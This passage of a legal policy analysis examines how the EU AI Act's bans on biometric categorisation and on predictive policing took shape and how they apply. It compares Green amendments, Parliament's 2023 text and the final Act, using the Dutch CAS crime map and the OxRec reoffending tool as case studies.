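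The Commission reads the whole exception as limited to datasets already lawfully acquired, whether or not the user is a police force. The grammar allows both readings, but the rest of the Act supports the Commission's. Recital 30 describes the exception as covering the labelling, filtering or categorisation of lawfully acquired datasets, and mentions law enforcement only as an example of where this might be useful. The Act's legal basis also supports this reading. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the rules on police use of biometric categorisation rest on the EU treaty's data protection article, while most of the bans rest on its internal market article. Legislators would have had little reason to choose a separate legal basis for restricting the police if they meant to leave them unrestricted.

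AlgorithmWatch's statement is therefore probably too broad, though the narrower reading still gives the police a lot of discretion. The Commission's examples involve suspected child abuse images, which officers may sort by a victim's age, gender, hair colour or scars, or by the length of an abuser's fingers. None of those traits is on the banned list, so the police need no exception to use them. For the police wording to have any effect, it must allow some sorting by race or another listed trait. Police could then argue that they may filter lawfully obtained recordings by race, even if they may not run a live camera that labels people as they walk past. That distinction is weak, because live footage becomes a recording as soon as the police store it.

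EU data protection rules for the police limit this somewhat by prohibiting profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. But the Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security, as AlgorithmWatch points out, so on either reading the ban does not cover an intelligence service using them for that purpose. The ban also does not stop European companies from selling banned systems to police forces outside the EU, although Parliament had wanted to prohibit those exports.

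### The case for a narrow ban

García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, cautions that more prohibition does not necessarily protect rights better. For example, a developer testing whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group has to know which group each person in the test data belongs to. If nobody recorded this, software can label their photographs by ethnic group. Amendment 1289 would have banned such labelling, although the Act's high-risk rules may require it.

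The 2026 amendment made these checks easier by extending the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not change the categorisation ban, and the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it rolled back nothing already in force. The proposed amendment to Article 5 that Van Sparrentak signed concerned only nudifier apps and did not seek a wider categorisation ban. In the same set of proposals, the European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), a member of the Left tried to remove every exception from the ban on live facial recognition.

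Automatic labels are a poor basis for bias testing if the labelling software makes more mistakes with some groups than others. Asking people to state their own ethnicity avoids that problem but is impractical for millions of existing images.

The Act's definition of biometric categorisation leaves out categorisation that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A shopping website may therefore use a filter that analyses a customer's face to show how a pair of glasses would look on her. A social network that infers its users' politics from their photographs to send them targeted messages does not qualify, since it has no technical need to do so.

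Police searches by description are harder to judge. If a witness saw a tall man with red hair, software can save officers hours of watching recordings, but when the description is mainly of someone's ethnicity, the same search produces a list of innocent people from one minority.

These arguments all support exceptions, which legislators could have added to a broad ban instead of limiting the ban to a closed list of traits. But a broad ban would also have covered harmless uses that nobody thought to exempt, such as the software that reads heart traces.

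### Automated gender recognition

Software that labels people as male or female was one of the campaigners' main targets. It infers gender from the face, body or voice, and most systems offer only two answers. Such a system will always mislabel non-binary people, and it may mislabel trans people whose appearance does not match what it learned from its training images. Access Now argues that this can undermine the rights of gender non-conforming people, and names Herta Security, a Spanish company that offered gender and racial profiling with its facial recognition.

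Days before the Commission published its proposal, a cross-party group of European lawmakers warned that the coming rules would not ban AI systems that detect gender, sexuality, race or disability, as The Star reported in *EU urged to ban ‘discriminatory’ AI tools that detect gender or sexuality* (2021). Two years later, Parliament seemed to agree with them. Campaigners welcomed its vote in a statement carried by EUbusiness, and the statement listed perceived gender among the traits covered. The final Act still bans systems that infer sexuality or race, but negotiators dropped gender during the trilogue.

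Van Sparrentak's clearest contribution on this point is her signature at the top of amendment 1289, which would have banned gender recognition, among other things. In the Greens/EFA release on the 2023 vote, Lagodinsky, not van Sparrentak, mentioned gender.

### One camera, two users

Suppose a company sells a camera system that labels each passer-by's sex, ethnicity and presumed religion. A shop installs it at its entrance, and later the local police install it in the street.

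| Label | Greens' amendments, June 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Act in force: shop | Act in force: police, live camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Banned | Banned | Allowed, but the shop must inform people | Allowed, and police may not have to inform people |
| Ethnicity or religion, inferred from the face | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned as the Commission reads the Act, allowed as AlgorithmWatch reads it |
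| Religion, inferred from a headscarf | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The Greens and Parliament treated the shop and the police alike. Under the final Act, the shop has to switch off the ethnicity label and stop inferring religion from faces, even if it keeps only daily totals. But it could change the labels to "woman", "dark skin" and "headscarf", none of which would be banned in itself on the Commission's reading. Data protection law would still apply, and turning someone away because of those labels could be illegal discrimination.

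The police could do the same with their live camera. If national law allowed it, they could also store the footage and argue that sorting it by ethnicity falls within the exception for lawfully acquired datasets.

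## Predictive policing: from people, groups and places to individual profiling alone

Predictive policing systems work mostly from records rather than faces or voices. They look for patterns in past crimes and use them to make a forecast, usually a score. Person-based systems score how likely individuals are to offend, and a high score may lead to extra checks or count against someone in court. Place-based systems score how likely crime is in a street or neighbourhood, and a high score usually brings more patrols. The Greens wanted to ban both kinds, but the final law bans only some scoring of people.

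### The feedback loop

Police records contain only the crimes that someone reported or an officer noticed, and officers notice more crime where they spend more time. If software uses those records to decide where to send officers, it can perpetuate past bias in policing.

In a simple example, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but police records show 60 offences in North and 40 in South because the police used to patrol North more heavily. The police have ten patrols, and each records five offences a year wherever it goes. If the software divides the patrols in proportion to the records, six go to North and record 30 offences, while four go to South and record 20. The totals are now 90 and 60. North still has 60 per cent of the recorded crime, so it gets six patrols again the next year. The new data seem to confirm the forecast, and the bias persists.

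The bias grows if the software concentrates patrols on the higher-ranked district. With eight patrols in North and two in South, the first year adds 40 records in North and 10 in South. North's share of recorded crime rises to 67 per cent after one year and 70 per cent after two, even though both districts still have the same amount of crime.

The strength of this loop depends on the offence. Most burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so records of it largely show where officers looked. A similar loop can affect individuals. Police check someone with a high score more often, which creates more records and raises the score further.

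### CAS, a Dutch crime map

The Dutch police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), a place-based system, for ten years. It began as a pilot in cities including Amsterdam and The Hague, and the police introduced it nationally in 2017, according to HSD Foundation's *National Police Able to Predict Crime with New Big Data System* (2017).

*Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register, describes how the software divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, the software counted the incidents of a given type of crime in or around it over 12 weeks, and the known suspects of that crime who lived nearby. It then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate from these counts the chance of another incident in the near future. Staff combined the resulting map with other police information before recommending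 where to send officers.

CAS relied on reports from citizens and businesses, which should have weakened the feedback loop. But the number of known suspects depended on whom the police had already identified. The reports were also biased, so the map could miss crime where people seldom went to the police.

The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. The justice minister explained why in written answers to a member of parliament, published as El Abassi and Van Weel's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026). He said CAS had helped several teams but its exact operational value was unclear. It no longer met the police's own standards, and fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth. He added that the effects of prevention are hard to measure, which is true, but in ten years the police could have compared similar districts with and without the map.

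The minister also said that the police had received no signs of actual discrimination, only concerns from groups such as Amnesty International. This is weak reassurance, because people stopped in the street can't know that the officer was there because of a map.

### OxRec, a Dutch reoffending score

The best-documented Dutch system that scores people belongs to the probation service, not the police. OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex, drug use, income and neighbourhood, to estimate the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within two years, and labels the risk low, medium or high. Probation officers must complete it for every report that advises prosecutors or judges, and they used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

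In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published an investigation, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. The inspectorate found that the software had contained errors since its introduction in 2018. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, and had given drug problems too little weight. The service had also left out two of the original model's variables, migration background and severe mental illness, without recalculating the rest.

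The inspectors simulated every combination of answers to estimate the effect of these flaws. For general reoffending, the tool gave the wrong risk category in about 21 per cent of cases, too low in 14 per cent and too high in 7 per cent. These are shares of possible profiles, so the number of real suspects affected is unknown. Most of the errors put people in a lower risk category than the model was designed to give, so the faults threatened public safety as well as suspects' rights.

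OxRec was a modest predictor even without the programming errors. Its developers had set its weights using data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Given a randomly chosen reoffender and non-reoffender, it ranked the reoffender as riskier 75 per cent of the time in Sweden but only 68 per cent in a Dutch validation study, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The inspectorate also found that income and neighbourhood could act as stand-ins for ethnicity, a problem that a law professor had raised in 2020 and the probation service had not investigated.

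The service has since paused OxRec. The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) said the aim was to bring it back after repairs because it makes advice more efficient and consistent.

### What the Greens added

Amendment 1318, as listed by Parltrack, would have banned the use of both CAS and OxRec. It would have prohibited police, criminal justice and migration authorities, and "other public authorities", from using AI to predict offences or "rule-breaking" by analysing data about individuals, groups or locations. It made no exception for systems whose results an official reviews.

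The term "rule-breaking" extended the ban far beyond policing. It would have stopped a tax office from using AI to predict which taxpayers would cheat, so the amendment fitted the child benefits scandal that van Sparrentak later invoked better than the final law does. It would also have stopped a food inspectorate from using AI to choose which restaurants to visit, because a restaurant is a location and poor hygiene breaks a rule. The amendment did not distinguish between such inspections and policing, although an unnecessary kitchen inspection does much less harm than an unjustified arrest.

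The Greens' ban was narrow in another respect, because it covered only use by public authorities. Companies could still have sold these systems, and a shopping centre could have used one to rate how likely its visitors were to steal.

Amendment 1323 covered migration separately. It would have stopped authorities from using AI to profile people for security, health or irregular immigration risks, which do not necessarily involve predicting an offence. The only exception was for identifying someone's care and support needs.

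The campaign for a ban predated the Greens' amendments. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, had called for one in September 2021, as Computer Weekly reported. In March 2022 it joined other groups in a wider appeal, Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*. The rapporteurs' draft followed in April and proposed a ban on assessing individuals but not places.

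Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the liberal Renew group, also backed a ban in June 2022. Her amendment 1223, listed in Parltrack's *97 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2021/0106(COD)*, would have banned selling or using AI to assess individuals' risk of offending through profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour. An accompanying recital cited human dignity and a "particular risk of discrimination", the same reasons that Fair Trials' *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI* quotes from the rapporteurs' draft, so she was supporting their approach. Her amendment on migration, 1313, shares much of its wording with the Greens' 1323, including the exception for care needs. Both probably drew on a text from campaigners.

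The Greens mainly proposed extending the rapporteurs' ban to places and to rule-breaking that is not a crime. Parliament's 2023 text kept the rapporteurs' structure but moved some way towards the Greens by extending the ban to assessments of groups and to administrative offences, and by listing a person's location among the characteristics that a banned system might use. Under that text, police could not have scored a person as dangerous for living in a high-crime street, but they could probably still have scored the street itself. The Left had tabled an alternative to amendment 1318, so these changes can't be credited to the Greens alone. Amendment 1323 failed, and both Parliament's text and the final Act kept risk assessment in migration as high-risk.

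### Article 5(1)(d), phrase by phrase

The final law bans AI systems that assess or predict "the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence", if they do so "based solely on" profiling or on assessing the person's "personality traits and characteristics".

The ban covers only predictions about "natural persons", meaning human beings, so customs officers may use AI to predict which companies will commit fraud. The final Act omits Parliament's reference to groups, but the European Commission considers that a system still profiles an individual when it applies a group profile, such as that of a typical terrorist, to that person.

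The words "criminal offence" exclude the administrative offences that Parliament had added. A tax office may therefore use AI to look for irregularities in tax returns, but not to predict criminal tax fraud solely from a profile that includes dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. Governments cannot avoid the ban by calling a crime an administrative offence, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law.

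The examples of "personality traits and characteristics" in recital 42 go beyond psychology and include nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car. Parliament's text had also listed past criminal behaviour, which the final ban omits.

"Solely" is the hardest word to apply. EU law defines profiling so broadly that a score calculated from someone's age, address and convictions is based entirely on profiling. Read literally, the ban would therefore cover most such scores, including OxRec. Under the Commission's guidelines, other elements can take a system outside the ban only if they are "real, substantial and meaningful", so adding a token question to the form would not be enough.

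The article exempts AI that helps officials assess whether someone is involved in a crime, if their assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" with a direct link to that crime. In one of the European Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark web chats about buying weapons. Officers may then use AI that combines crime maps with number-plate data to support the investigation.

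The Commission applies the same exception to judges considering pre-trial detention and to decisions on early release from prison. This reading is more generous, because the facts in those cases concern an earlier offence, while the score predicts a new one in which the person is not yet involved. The Court of Justice could take a narrower view.

### When does a human assessment count?

The Dutch inspectorate wrote that OxRec appears at first sight to meet the definition of a banned system, but classed it as high-risk because the probation officer's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. Four Dutch academics, including Bijlsma and Bex, agree that the officer's role is decisive. They note in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (2026) that using OxRec without human involvement would be a banned practice.

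Officers' conclusions matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases. They might have reached the same view unaided rather than copied it, but the software asked for their conclusion immediately after showing them the score, and a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. The Commission's guidelines require overseers of such a system to understand its limits, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that OxRec's users had not received enough explanation to do so.

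The probation service had a different defence, that OxRec was not AI because it did not keep learning. Bijlsma and colleagues reject this because the Act does not require continuous learning, but they see a stronger argument in OxRec's use of a statistical method from 1972, in which people choose the variables and the computer only calculates their weights. They consider the boundary between such statistics and AI unsettled. The inspectorate counts OxRec as AI, but not three other probation tools, used for male sex offenders, because people devised their scoring rules. On the inspectorate's view, the Act therefore does not regulate those tools, although officers agree with them in 82 per cent of cases, more often than with OxRec. Amendment 1318 would have left the same gap, because it too applied only to AI systems.

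### Crime maps and the case for a partial ban

The European Commission says the ban does not cover place-based systems because, in principle, they do not assess a specific individual. But if police add a street's crime score to a resident's profile, the system becomes person-based and the ban may apply. An ordinary crime map does not seem to be high-risk either, since the relevant entries in Annex III concern tools that assess people. Data protection law offers little help when the data are anonymous, as the police say they are in CAS.

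Supporters of these tools argue that they help police forces with scarce resources act before a crime happens. Without a map to guide patrols, officers may rely on habit or on whichever residents complain most. The Dutch probation service similarly argues that combining an OxRec score with an officer's judgement is better than relying on gut feeling. These are reasonable arguments for tools that work, but the Dutch authorities did not check well enough whether theirs did. The probation service used faulty software for seven years, and the police could not establish what CAS added.

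Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, written after the trilogue but before the final text appeared, called the result "significantly weaker" than Parliament's version. It objected above all that the ban omitted geographic systems, which it said police forces across Europe use despite evidence that they reinforce racism. It blamed member states for trying to weaken the bans, and said that an early Council compromise would not have stopped any of the discriminatory systems then in use. Fair Trials had campaigned for a full ban, but it was right that the final ban would not cover crime maps. Its claim about racism is harder to test for CAS, because the police never established whether the map led to unequal treatment.

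Fair Trials also criticised the exemption that lets police keep their high-risk systems out of the public database. Without public information about these systems, outsiders are less likely to discover faults like those in OxRec. The Dutch government publishes many of its algorithms in a national register, but the AI Act does not require other countries to do the same.

### Systems in use since the ban

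Police forces elsewhere in Europe still use predictive systems. In June 2025 the civil liberties organisation Statewatch published research on such systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Wahl (2025) summarised this research in *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*. About a year after the Commission issued its guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under any of the Article 5 bans.

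Enforcement did not cause the Dutch withdrawals either. According to NL Times' *RTI-G*, the police had stopped using RTI-G, an algorithm that predicted who would become violent, by August 2023. Negotiators had not yet agreed on the ban. The police dropped CAS because of its quality, and the probation service paused OxRec after the inspectorate found the faults. The minister told parliament in March 2026 that he saw no need for restrictions beyond the AI Act.

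### Three tools under three texts

The table compares three systems, all assumed to count as AI: a police score that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status; a burglary map like CAS; and a reoffending score that a probation officer weighs against other evidence.

| Tool | Greens' amendments, June 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Act in force |
|---|---|---|---|
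| Terrorism score from personal characteristics | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Burglary map | Banned | Probably allowed | Allowed, and apparently not high-risk |
| Reoffending score with an officer's review | Banned | Banned | High-risk, as the Commission and the Dutch inspectorate read the Act |

The police could not make the terrorism score legal just by having an officer approve each result, because that approval adds no facts about a crime. They could use AI to help assess someone they already had concrete evidence against.

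The burglary map would remain legal even if it led police to patrol the same poor neighbourhood repeatedly, as long as they did not use its scores to profile the residents. Parliament's text mentioned the past criminal behaviour of groups, so it might have covered a map that counted known suspects, as CAS did.

Parliament would have banned the reoffending score even with the officer's review. Under the final Act, the score's legality depends on that review, and a probation officer who simply copied the score into the report would probably violate Article 5.
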